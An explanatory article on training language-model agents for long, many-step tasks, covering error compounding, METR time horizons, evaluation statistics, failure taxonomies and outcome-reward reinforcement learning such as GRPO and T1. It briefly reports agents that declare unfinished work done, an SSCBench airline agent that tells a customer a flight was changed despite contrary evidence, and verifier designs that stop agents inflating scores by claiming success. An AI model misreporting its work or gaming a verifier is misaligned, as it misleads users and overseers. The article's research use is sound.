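# Training language-model agents to stay reliable on long tasks

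## What training for long tasks tries to change

A language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece (a token) at a time. A language-model agent is a language model running in a loop with access to tools. The model writes an action, such as a command or a search query. A program carries out the action in an environment, such as a file system or a website, and returns the result as text. The model reads the result and writes its next action. Developers build agents to repair software, browse the web and run experiments. Agents that handle short tasks well often fail on tasks that need dozens or hundreds of actions. Training for long tasks covers the methods developers use to try to narrow that gap.

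An agent might be asked to fix a booking program that shows some customers the wrong date, given the bug report, a copy of the code and a command line. It lists the files, searches for the code that handles dates, reproduces the bug, edits a function, runs the tests, and works through new errors until it reports that the bug is fixed. One action and its result make up a *turn*, or step, and the full record of turns in an attempt is a *trajectory*. A *verifier*, here a set of tests that the agent never saw, decides whether the attempt succeeded. The task's *horizon* is the number of turns it needs, perhaps forty for this bug, and the *turn budget* is the most turns the developer allows in one attempt. An agent that hasn't finished when the budget runs out fails, even if its work was sound up to then.

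*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, reports that agent runs take from 10 to more than 100 turns. In one set-up it cites on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, attempts averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Horizon is a property of the task, and *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes it from the amount of text a model can read at once and from the system's ability to keep information between sessions. The paper also distinguishes the model from its harness, the surrounding software that runs the loop, executes the tools and retries failed calls, and reports that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness. A comparison meant to show that training helped on long tasks therefore needs the same harness and turn budget before and after training.

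### Two ways to train an agent

Supervised fine-tuning takes a model that can already write text and code and trains it on recorded trajectories of good work by people or a stronger model. At each turn, training adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded action more probable. It minimises −Σ log π(aₜ | hₜ), where hₜ is everything in the trajectory before turn t, aₜ is the recorded action and π is the probability the model gives to that action. The method needs no live environment during training. Its weakness is that clean demonstrations contain few mistakes, so the model gets little practice in the situations that its own mistakes create. If the booking program has two similar date functions and the agent edits the wrong one, it may have no example of how to recover.

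In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a task itself and the verifier scores the attempt. Training then makes the actions in an attempt more likely if it scored above a baseline and less likely if it scored below. GRPO, a widely used version, takes the baseline from a group of attempts at the same task. According to Zhang, developers around 2022 rewarded single replies of about 500 tokens, scored by a model of human preferences. They then moved on to long chains of mathematical reasoning with answers that a program could check, and later to agents that act over many turns. In all these settings, the simplest form of the method gives every action in an attempt the same credit. If an attempt scores poorly because of a wrong tool call at turn 3, training penalizes the dozens of correct actions that follow as much as the mistake.

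### Counting successes

Because a language model normally chooses its words with some randomness, an agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Researchers therefore use three measures:

- *pass@1*, or single-attempt success, is the probability that one attempt completes the task.
- *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds.
- *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed.

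For an agent that completes the booking repair 60% of the time, pass@1 is 60%, which is the relevant figure for someone who runs the agent once and accepts the result. With three attempts, pass@3 is 1 − 0.4³, or 94%, and pass^3 is 0.6³, or 22%. Pass@3 matters to a developer who can run the agent three times and has tests good enough to pick out the working repair. Pass^3 matters to a company that needs the agent to get the same kind of job right for every customer.

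### Why length hurts

Suppose that an agent makes an error at each step with probability e, and that it notices and repairs a share r of its errors. Each step then leaves an unrepaired error behind with probability e(1 − r). If a single unrepaired error is enough to spoil the task, success over n steps takes n clean steps in a row:

P(success) = (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

With an error rate of 2% per step, the formula gives the following.

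| Errors and repair | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0.02, no repair | 82% | 36% | 13% | 2% |
| e = 0.02, half repaired | 90% | 61% | 37% | 13% |
| e = 0.01, no repair | 90% | 61% | 37% | 13% |
| e = 0.02, four fifths repaired | 96% | 82% | 67% | 45% |

An agent that gets 98 steps in 100 right looks competent over ten steps but finishes a hundred-step task only about one time in eight. The success rate over n steps is close to exp(−n·e(1 − r)), where e is the error rate per step and r is the fraction of errors the agent repairs. Repairing half of the errors therefore helps as much as making half as many, and a developer who wants the same success rate on tasks twice as long has to halve the rate of unrepaired errors.

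Repair uses up turns. If each repair in the last row took five extra turns, a hundred-step task would grow by about eight turns and success would fall from 67% to 65%. The effect is small here, but it could matter a good deal under a tight turn limit.

Real errors break the formula's assumptions. They are not independent, because an agent that misreads the bug report at turn 2 may get the next thirty turns wrong for the same reason. Suppose errors cluster so that half of all attempts have none and the other half have a 4% error rate. The average is still 2%, but success over a hundred steps is 51% instead of 13%. Errors also often surface many turns after the agent makes them, when later work depends on them and they are harder to fix. Some errors do no harm. So the formula is a poor guide to any particular agent's success rate, and is more useful for showing which quantities a developer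 can try to change.

Two of those quantities are in the formula. Training can lower e, so that the agent picks the right date function in the first place, or raise r, so that the agent notices from a failing test that it picked the wrong one and goes back. The formula only covers attempts that reach step n, but agents can also stop early. Chen and colleagues list declaring a half-finished job done among the typical failures on long tasks, and agents also run out of budget. If one attempt in five ended early for such reasons, the 67% in the table would fall to 54%. Keeping the agent going to the end is therefore a separate goal for training, since a lower error rate won't necessarily achieve it.

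### How far reliable length trails possible length

The best-known measurements of task length come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Its "time horizon" is measured in human working time, whereas the horizon defined above is measured in turns. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled people to do its tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long successful attempts take. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve that estimates the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the estimated chance of success is 50% and 80%.

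The 50% and 80% horizons are far apart. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added in December 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR has since enlarged its set of tasks and corrected an error in its calculation, but the 50% figure barely changed. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a table drawn from METR's data file in October 2026, lists it as about 4.9 hours, with a confidence interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that METR added in May 2026, has a 50% horizon of about sixteen hours, and Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts its 80% horizon at about 4 hours. METR calls measurements above sixteen hours unreliable with those tasks, so the true gap between the two could well be larger.

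Under the error formula, the length at which success falls to 50% is always about 3.1 times the length at which it falls to 80%. For Opus 4.5, the ratio was nearly 11. The comparison is loose because the formula counts agent steps and the horizons are in human minutes, but a ratio that large suggests that some failures on short tasks have little to do with length. The ratio is also statistically uncertain. Fithian (2026), *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 human minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes is in that range, where a small change in success changes the horizon a lot.

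A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that the agent has an even chance on every task of that length. METR tested an agent built on GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The agent succeeded every time on roughly a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on each task in the mixed third, its single-attempt success rate would average 50%, the same as if every task were a coin toss. But its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts (pass@3) would be about 63% instead of 88%, and its chance of succeeding in all three (pass^3) would be about 38% instead of 13%. Retrying would therefore help such an agent less than the average suggests, and its successes would be more repeatable.

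The individual horizons are also uncertain. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) notes that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval was this wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, which left METR with little evidence for an upper limit. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, posted on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for error in the times humans take to complete the tasks. The horizons could then shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the rate at which they double moved by less than 10%. METR revised the measure in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The revision adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated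 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Even 80% may be too low a bar. Gary Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a chart built on 50% success doesn't address reliable performance at all, and that there is plenty of room for improvement at 80% and more at 95%. METR answers that measuring a 99% horizon, the length of task an agent can complete 99 times in 100, would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and that a few broken ones could distort the result. It expects the trend at higher reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%. That may be right, but the rate of growth doesn't give the 99% horizon itself, which someone would want to know before leaving an agent unsupervised.

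The length of task that agents can complete reliably looks even shorter for work inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success on research tasks worth two to four hours of human work rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, the latter after an upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. METR's figures are in hours partly because METR measures task length by how long its testers take without background on the task, and an insider might work up to ten times faster. Success also varies with the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code for the company's serving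 systems.

### What developers can do about it

Developers have several ways to reduce errors and improve repair and persistence. The most direct is to reward the finished task, which in principle improves all three but doesn't show which steps contributed to success. Some developers therefore divide the reward among the steps or train a separate model to score each one. To raise the repair rate, they can fine-tune the agent on recorded mistakes and their repairs, have it learn from its own errors during reinforcement learning, or make tools fail on purpose so that it gets enough practice with faults. They can also start with short tasks or mild faults and increase the difficulty as the agent improves.

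Any of these methods may raise the success rate under the conditions it trains for without making the agent more dependable elsewhere. After training, the agent in the booking example might find the right date function every time but stop before running the tests. Or it might cope well with tools that report an error but accept a wrong date from a tool without checking it. Each method's value depends on whether the failures it targets disappear or only move to another step, another form or another test condition.

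## Recording failures before and after training

To judge whether training removed an agent's failures or only moved them, a developer needs to know how the agent failed beforehand. The developer can keep a copy of the untrained model and test it later, but anyone who chooses the measurements after seeing the trained agent's results will be tempted to pick the ones that improved. It is safer to settle the measurements first, along with a set of test tasks that training never touches, and to use the same harness and verifier for both models. There are six things to record:

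1. Clean pass@1, with every tool working normally.
2. Success under injected faults, on the same tasks, while the developer makes some tools fail or return wrong results.
3. The share of erring runs that still succeed: of the runs that contain at least one mistake, the fraction that complete the task anyway.
4. Repeated runs of the same task, with a separate result for each task.
5. Success at several turn budgets, because an agent may do better only when it has more turns to use.
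6. A failure inventory, which counts failed runs by type under fixed labels.

The choice of test tasks can also make an agent appear to improve when it hasn't. If the developer tests only on tasks that the untrained agent failed in a trial run, some of them will be tasks it completes half the time. It will complete about half of those on a second try without any training. Choosing tasks without regard to earlier results avoids the problem.

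### How many runs a comparison needs

A success rate measured over n independent runs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true success rate. For 400 runs near 50% success, that is 2.5 percentage points. The difference between two models, each measured this way, has a standard error of about 3.5 points and a 95% margin of error of about 7 points. Chance alone could therefore explain a rise in pass@1 from 48% before training to 54% after it.

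| Runs per model | 95% margin on the difference, near 50% success |
|---|---|
| 100 | 13.9 points |
| 400 | 6.9 points |
| 1,600 | 3.5 points |
| 6,400 | 1.7 points |

The table assumes that every run is a separate piece of evidence, as it would be if 400 runs covered 400 different tasks. Developers often have fewer tasks than that and run each one several times. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, work out how much the repeats add. They treat each task as having its own success probability ρ, and consider M tasks with N runs each. The variance of the average success rate is then

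Var = (τ² + E[ρ(1 − ρ)]/N) / M

where τ² is the variance of ρ from task to task and E[ρ(1 − ρ)] is the average run-to-run variance within a task. Extra runs shrink only the run-to-run term, while extra tasks shrink both. In their simulation of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, the standard error was 7.3 points. A developer who treated the 400 runs as independent would have calculated 2.5 points and thought the result nearly three times as precise as it was.

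Milletarì and Kundu drew the success probabilities in that simulation evenly between 0 and 1. Under the same assumption, the formula gives an expected standard error of 2.5 points for 400 tasks run once, 3.8 points for 80 tasks run five times and 6.8 points for 20 tasks run 20 times. With 400 runs, spreading them over as many tasks as possible therefore gives the best estimate of average success on new tasks. Comparing two models on the same tasks also helps, because a task that is hard for both adds nothing to the difference between them. The remaining error comes from run-to-run noise and from training helping some tasks more than others.

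Repeated runs are still necessary to see which tasks changed. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen-3.8-27b before and after reinforcement learning on Thinkingbox, a benchmark of business tasks in five areas. The average success rate rose in every area, by between 3.9 points in retail and 14.5 points in banking support. Of the 507 tasks, however, the observed success rate rose on 291, fell on 126 and stayed the same on 90. Only 164 of the changes were large enough for their 95% interval to exclude zero. Chance alone would produce about 25 of those, so many of the changes must be real, but most of the individual changes could be noise. With 20 runs of each task per model, a success rate near 50% has to change by about 31 points for the interval to exclude zero.

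The paper reports errors of about 1 point on each average gain, which is close to what run-to-run noise alone would give with 20 runs per task. These errors seem to apply only to the 507 tasks, and the uncertainty for new tasks of the same kind would be larger.

Repeated runs also let the developer estimate pass@k and pass^k. If an agent completes a task in c of N runs, the unbiased estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose k of the c successes divided by the number of ways to choose k of the N runs. For 12 successes in 20 runs, this gives a pass^3 of 19.3%. Cubing the observed 60% gives 21.6%, and this method overestimates pass^3 on average. The developer should calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results, since cubing the overall success rate is inaccurate when tasks differ as much as they did in METR's test of the GPT-5 agent. On Thinkingbox, the trained model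 clearly led on single attempts, but its lead was within the margin of error for pass@5 and pass@20. That would fit training that mainly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve sometimes.

### Accuracy and reliability

An agent can succeed more often without becoming more reliable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) draw on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries to divide reliability into four dimensions, which they measure with twelve metrics.

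| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do repeated runs of a task go the same way? | Outcome; mix of actions; order of actions; use of money, time and other resources |
| Robustness | Does success hold up when conditions change? | Tool faults; changed data formats and tool interfaces; reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does the agent's stated confidence match its results? | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
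| Safety | How often does the agent break rules, and how much harm follows? | Compliance; severity of harm |

A calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. Discrimination is the agent's ability to give higher confidence to tasks it gets right than to tasks it gets wrong. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination by averaging the squared gap between confidence and outcome.

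Researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each model attempted every task five times in normal conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions, changed the data formats and made tools fail with a probability of 0.2. Accuracy rose steadily from older to newer models. Overall reliability, an average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Calibration improved, but on GAIA the newest models were no better, and in some cases worse, at telling which of their own answers were wrong. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

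Part of the gap between accuracy and reliability may come from how consistency is defined. The outcome score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the observed success rate over repeated runs. It equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Training that takes a task from never solved to solved half the time lowers the score from 1 to 0, even though the agent has improved. A fall in consistency is worrying when it comes from tasks the agent used to solve every time, so developers should also check the success rate on each task. They should use the same number of runs before and after training, because the score depends on it. With five runs, a task that the agent solves half the time scores 0.2 on average instead of 0, because the observed rate varies around one half.

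The study by Rabanser and colleagues is limited because it used one harness per benchmark and a language model to judge safety. If task difficulty were spread evenly, as Milletarì and Kundu assumed, a success rate on τ-bench from 26 tasks with five runs each would have a standard error of nearly 7 percentage points, so small differences between models on that benchmark mean little.

### Testing with faulty tools

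Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness to faults as success with faulty tools divided by success with working tools, capped at 1. This ratio can improve while the agent gets worse. For example, an agent that falls from 60% to 50% with working tools and from 48% to 45% with faulty ones raises its ratio from 0.80 to 0.90, so the developer should record both success rates along with the ratio. Most of the models they tested scored near 1, but the faults were mainly obvious errors such as failed logins and timeouts. An agent may do much worse when a tool returns a wrong answer that looks right.

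When a tool returns a convincing false result, a failed run doesn't by itself show what the agent did wrong. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent asked to change a customer's flight. The researchers block the change but let the tool report success. In one run, the agent tells the customer that the flight has changed and only afterwards looks up the reservation, which still lists the old flight. In another, the agent looks up the reservation first, sees the old flight and makes the same claim anyway. Both agents give the customer the same false answer, but only the second ignored evidence it already had.

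He and colleagues therefore accept a fault for testing only if the agent could have found sufficient evidence against it, through normal use of its tools, before first using the affected information. For example, a product record that lists the available sizes doesn't show that an order contains the wrong size until the agent knows which record belongs to that order. For each run, the researchers record whether the evidence appeared before or after the agent first used the information, or never appeared.

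The 1,191 runs with faults came from five agent configurations in two τ-bench environments, one for retail and one for airlines. In 44 runs, the agent acted on the false information and the run also contained evidence against it. That evidence appeared before the agent first used the information in 17 of those runs and too late to prevent that use in the other 27. Only the 17 can be counted as cases of an agent disregarding evidence.

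A run in which the agent never checked its tools' reports is still a failure, since it could have checked them. The inventory should record such runs separately from those in which the agent disregarded evidence, because the first kind calls for training the agent to check and the second for training it to act on what it has read. Separating them probably takes some human reading, because He and colleagues found that automatic analysis could identify the runs in which the agent acted on false information but couldn't reliably find the step at which it first did so.

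### Labelling the failures

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to catalogue failures on long tasks. It introduces HORIZON, a benchmark that covers websites, operating-system commands, database queries and a simulated two-armed robot. The researchers start with short tasks and lengthen them step by step. For operating-system and database tasks, they insert extra steps that the agent can't skip. For web and robot tasks, they join several independent tasks into one. Each longer set of tasks includes all of the shorter set plus new, longer tasks. They ran GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, both from 2025, and collected 3,132 trajectories, of which 1,995 failed.

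Success stayed fairly steady as tasks grew longer, then dropped sharply at a length that varied by domain. On the robot tasks, the GPT-5 model's success rate fell from 93% on the shortest tasks to 41%, 26% and 7% with increasing length. If the longest tasks were four of the shortest joined end to end, and errors were independent, it would still have completed about 74% of them. But the robot agent wrote its whole plan in advance and saw no results along the way, so it could not correct its mistakes. The web and operating-system tasks are also imperfect evidence about length, because the researchers built them from tasks that GPT-5-mini had completed in a baseline run, and some of those successes were probably lucky.

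A language model then judged the failed trajectories and sorted them into seven categories:

| Category | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Environment | A page, tool or system changes or fails and the agent doesn't notice |
| Instruction | The request is unclear, or the agent follows only part of it |
| False assumption | The agent treats a guess as a fact |
| Planning error | The agent chooses the wrong steps or the wrong order |
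| Catastrophic forgetting | The agent ignores an early instruction that it can still read |
| History error accumulation | The agent keeps building on an early mistake |
| Memory limitation | Earlier information no longer fits in the text the model can read |

Wang and colleagues regard the last three as mostly confined to long tasks. They also report that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks get longer, but readers can't check this because the published breakdowns are only by domain and by model. Planning errors account for 95% of failures in the robot domain, 75% on the web and 37% in the operating system. The robot figure is unsurprising because that agent only writes plans. The judge found history error accumulation in about one operating-system run and nowhere else, although this type of failure is supposed to be typical of long tasks.

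That gap may have more to do with the labels than with the agents. In one example, an agent counting error messages in log files finds eight lines where it expected seven, then starts counting the files in an unrelated folder. Wang and colleagues call this history error accumulation, but a planning error or forgetting would fit about as well. They describe the categories as overlapping, yet the percentages appear to give each failure a single label. In their worked examples, they check for environment failures first, then broken instructions, then invented facts, and only then the other four categories. An agent that forgets an early instruction to leave a table alone and changes it has also broken an instruction, so under this rule the failure would never count as forgetting.

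To check the labels, two experts labelled the same 40 failed trajectories and reached a kappa of 0.61. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. With so few trajectories, the 95% interval is roughly 0.4 to 0.8. The judge reached a kappa of 0.84 with one human annotator. It is odd that this is higher than the agreement between the two experts, and it could mean that the judge had learned one person's reading of the categories. Forty trajectories are also too few to test categories that occur once in a thousand.

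The paper's numbers don't always match. It puts false assumptions, forgetting and memory limitation at 27.5% of all failures, but its figures for the two models give a total of about 15%. Some captions also name older models than the text does. HORIZON's categories are a reasonable starting point, but its percentages are too uncertain to serve as a baseline for other agents.

A developer can make a record of failures more dependable by writing the labelling rules before training and having the same judge label runs from the original and trained models without knowing which model produced them. People should then check a sample from each model. If the judge changes between labelling the two sets of runs, a difference in the labels may come from the judge rather than the training.

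An inventory of failed runs can't give the recovery rate, which is the share of runs with a mistake that still succeed, because it leaves out mistakes in successful runs. HORIZON has this limitation, since its judge labelled only failures. To measure recovery, the developer has to look for mistakes in successful runs as well. In a made-up example, 30 of 100 runs before training contain no mistake and succeed, and 20 of the other 70 succeed despite a mistake. After training, 45 of 100 runs contain no mistake and succeed, and 10 of the other 55 succeed despite a mistake. Pass@1 rises from 50% to 55%, while the recovery rate falls from 29% to 18%. The agent may have become worse at repairing mistakes, or training may have removed the mistakes that were easiest to repair. The developer would have to read the trajectories to find out which.

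### Counts and shares

Researchers often report failure types as shares of all failures, as Wang and colleagues do. Training changes the number of failures, so the same share can mean very different numbers of failed runs before and after. The following example uses made-up numbers for an agent that makes 100 runs before training and 100 after.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
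| Failed runs | 60 | 50 |
| Agent stopped too early | 24 (40% of failures) | 30 (60% of failures) |
| All other failures | 36 (60% of failures) | 20 (40% of failures) |

The share of failed runs in which the agent stopped too early rose by half, from 40% to 60%, while the number of such runs rose by a quarter, from 24 to 30. The share can rise even when the number falls. If the trained agent had failed 40 times and stopped too early in 20 of those runs, the share would have risen from 40% to 50% while the number fell from 24 to 20.

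Sampling error makes the shares even more misleading. The share of early stops rose by 20 points, which looks statistically significant because the 95% margin on that change is about 18 points. But the count of early stops rose by six runs in 100, well within its margin of about 12. The drop in total failures from 60 to 50 is also within its margin of about 14. Only the fall in other failures, from 36 to 20, is larger than chance would readily produce. The share of early stops rose mainly because other failures became rarer, and there is little evidence that the agent stops early more often.

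In HORIZON, planning errors make up 65% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 47% of Claude 4 Sonnet's, or about 43 and 28 per 100 runs. Memory limitation accounts for about 12 and 1 per 100. Counting per 100 runs gives both models the same denominator, but the comparison is still rough because they didn't attempt the same mix of tasks.

Comparing failure counts takes many runs, because each type of failure occurs in only some of them. If early stops rose from 24 to 30 per 100 runs, the developer would need about 420 runs per model for the difference to fall outside the 95% margin of error. They would need more if the labels were noisy or the runs repeated the same few tasks.

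## Rewarding the finished task

After recording how the untrained agent fails, a developer can begin training with the simplest kind of reward, given once for the finished task. The developer needs a way to recognise a completed task but doesn't have to judge individual steps.

### One round of training

A training task consists of an instruction, an environment to work in and a verifier. For software, the verifier usually runs two kinds of test, which *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) calls fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and must pass after the repair. If a booking system saves the wrong date, for example, such a test might book a room and check the date. Pass-to-pass tests already pass and must keep passing, which catches a repair that fixes the date but breaks payments. Developers need many such tasks, and *GLM-5* (2026) reports more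 than 10,000 software environments, plus terminal and search tasks.

The verifier should check the state of the environment and ignore the agent's account of it. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), the environment records every check itself and computes the score from that record, so the agent can't raise its score by claiming that its program is correct.

The agent attempts each task several times, and in the simplest case the verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO converts the rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse an attempt did than the others in its group:

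Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here rᵢ is the reward of attempt i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose the agent attempts the booking repair eight times and succeeds twice. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

Training then adjusts the model to increase the following sum over every token j of every attempt i:

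Σᵢ Σⱼ mᵢⱼ · min(ρᵢⱼAᵢ, clip(ρᵢⱼ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ)

The ratio ρ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the agent wrote it. Making the token more likely increases the sum if the advantage is positive and decreases it if the advantage is negative. The clip function limits ρ to a range, for example 0.8 to 1.2, so moving a token's probability further than that in one update doesn't increase the sum any more.

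The mask m keeps tool output out of the calculation. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) sets it to 1 for tokens the agent wrote and 0 for tokens a tool returned. The agent still reads the tool output but isn't trained to produce or avoid that text. Without the mask, a successful attempt full of error messages would train the model to write error messages. The updated model then makes the next batch of attempts.

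### Equal credit for every action

Because every action in an attempt gets the same credit, even the correct steps in the six failed booking repairs get −0.58. Similarly, if one of the two successful attempts deleted a configuration file at turn 5 and restored it at turn 15, training reinforces the deletion along with the repair.

The method can still work because these errors partly cancel over many attempts. Suppose half of all attempts run the existing tests before editing anything, and doing so raises success from 20% to 30%. Attempts that include this step then have an average advantage of about +0.12, while single attempts vary by about 1 in either direction. Detecting the benefit at the usual 95% level takes more than 300 attempts with the step. A bad deletion that the agent always repairs has almost no effect on success, so outcome rewards do little to remove it unless the repair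 sometimes fails or uses up the turn budget.

Giving every action equal credit can also help, because early actions may make a much later success possible. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model that summarises its own work when its context window fills up. The final reward applies to every token the model wrote, including the summaries, so training reinforces summaries that preserve what the model needs later.

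A bigger limitation is that GRPO learns only from groups whose attempts earn different rewards. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Groups of eight with at least one success and one failure |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 7.7% |

At a 1% success rate, the agent learns nothing from more than nine in ten groups of attempts, although each group may take hundreds of turns. Developers therefore often choose tasks of medium difficulty. *SWE-Universe* (2026) ran the model on its software tasks before training and removed those that were too hard or too easy. A 30-billion-parameter model then gained 10 percentage points with a pass/fail reward and a limit of 200 turns per attempt. Developers can also begin with shorter tasks, so the agent gets its first success sooner.

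At the bottom of the table, an agent that completes a task 99% of the time produces a failure to learn from in only 7.7% of its groups. When a group contains one failure, that failure gets an advantage of −2.65 and the seven successes get +0.38 each, so the signal is strong but rare. Raising success from 95% to 99% with outcome rewards alone therefore takes many attempts.

### T1: partial credit at large scale

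Yang and colleagues at Tencent trained T1 to work at a Linux command line. The model has 122 billion parameters, about 10 billion of them active for each token. The team generated training tasks by repeatedly adding steps to solved tasks, and kept a task only if a reference solution passed its verifier. A language model then audited the tasks and rejected those with hidden requirements, leaked tests, shortcuts or weak verifiers. The final set had 15,000 tasks.

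Many of these tasks were too hard for the model to finish, so a pass/fail reward would have been zero almost every time. Each verifier is a set of separate checks called assertions, and the reward is r = P/20, where P is the number that pass. The median task has 4 assertions, so completing it gives a reward of 0.2, while passing half the assertions in a 20-assertion task gives 0.5. The reward increases with verified progress, and passing the last assertion adds no more than passing the first, even though users usually need the whole task done.

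For the main run, the team trained a critic instead of using GRPO. The agent attempted each task once per round, and the critic, a second copy of the model, learned to predict the final reward from the trajectory so far. Each token's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that point, so different steps can receive different credit. Training started from a model already fine-tuned with supervised learning.

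| Benchmark | Original model | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks), solved | 43.8% | 49.4% | 64.0% |
| Terminal-Bench Hard (100 tasks), solved | 20.0% | 28.3% | 38.0% |
| Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench (46 tasks), average partial credit | 18.9 | 23.6 | 27.9 |

The first two benchmarks count only complete solutions, so training on partial credit did produce more finished tasks. The 64.0% is probably slightly too high, because it is the best result among the checkpoints that the team scored on the same benchmark during training. The smallest gain, 4.3 points, is on the benchmark with the longest tasks. That benchmark has only 46 tasks, so the gain could be due to chance.

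The description of T1 as an agent trained on more than 300 turns also needs qualifying, because 300 is near the maximum. The average training attempt grew from about 10 turns to about 21. In testing, attempts averaged 32 turns before reinforcement learning and 94 after it. (The paper also gives a limit of 60 turns for its tests, which can't be right for those attempts, and elsewhere mentions a ceiling of 500.) Success rose from 58% to 78% on Terminal-Bench 2.1's medium-difficulty tasks but only from 30% to 33% on the hard ones. On six unsolved tasks that the team examined, T1 worked for 164 to 473 turns and then ran out of time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used 6 to 40 turns. Training made the agent more persistent, but on some tasks this seems only to have delayed failure.

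Yang and colleagues say they haven't run a comparison in which only the reward changes, so T1's experiments don't isolate its effect. An earlier run with a pass/fail reward reached 47.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, below the fine-tuned model's 49.4%, but it also used different tasks, a different starting model and an untrained critic. A run with the per-assertion reward on about 37,000 unaudited tasks reached 59.9%, which suggests that most of the gain came from the reward and the better starting point, and a few points came from the audit.

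The evidence against GRPO is also thin. A GRPO run with the same reward solved 46 of the 89 tasks after both 10 and 20 training steps, while the main run solved 50 after 10. Yang and colleagues argue that GRPO is inefficient on long tasks, because a group can't finish until its slowest attempt does and because repeating a task eight times leaves room for fewer different tasks. The argument is sound, but a gap of four tasks in a 20-step run doesn't show how large the effect is.

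To avoid waiting for the slowest attempts, the system started 560 at a time, trained on the first 512 to finish and cancelled the rest. This put long tasks at a disadvantage. The cancelled attempts came disproportionately from the hardest kinds of task, where the agent's remaining failures are also concentrated.

### Reward design and model size

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) varied only the reward. Their agents planned trips in TravelPlanner, a simulated travel agency with six search tools. A plan succeeds only if it satisfies every commonsense rule, such as not inventing a hotel, and every hard constraint, such as the budget. The tasks are fairly short for this field, with example trajectories averaging about nine tool calls.

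The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on about 1,200 successful trajectories, then trained them with GRPO on 1,000 tasks, with eight attempts at each. They compared four rewards. The dense reward sums all the partial scores, including the fraction of rules satisfied. The semi-sparse reward gives credit for satisfying a whole category of rules and for overall success. The pass/fail reward counts only overall success, and the staged reward moves from dense to pass/fail during training.

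| Success on 1,000 test tasks | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning only | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% |
| Dense reward | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% |
| Semi-sparse reward | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Pass/fail reward | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% |
| Staged reward | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% |

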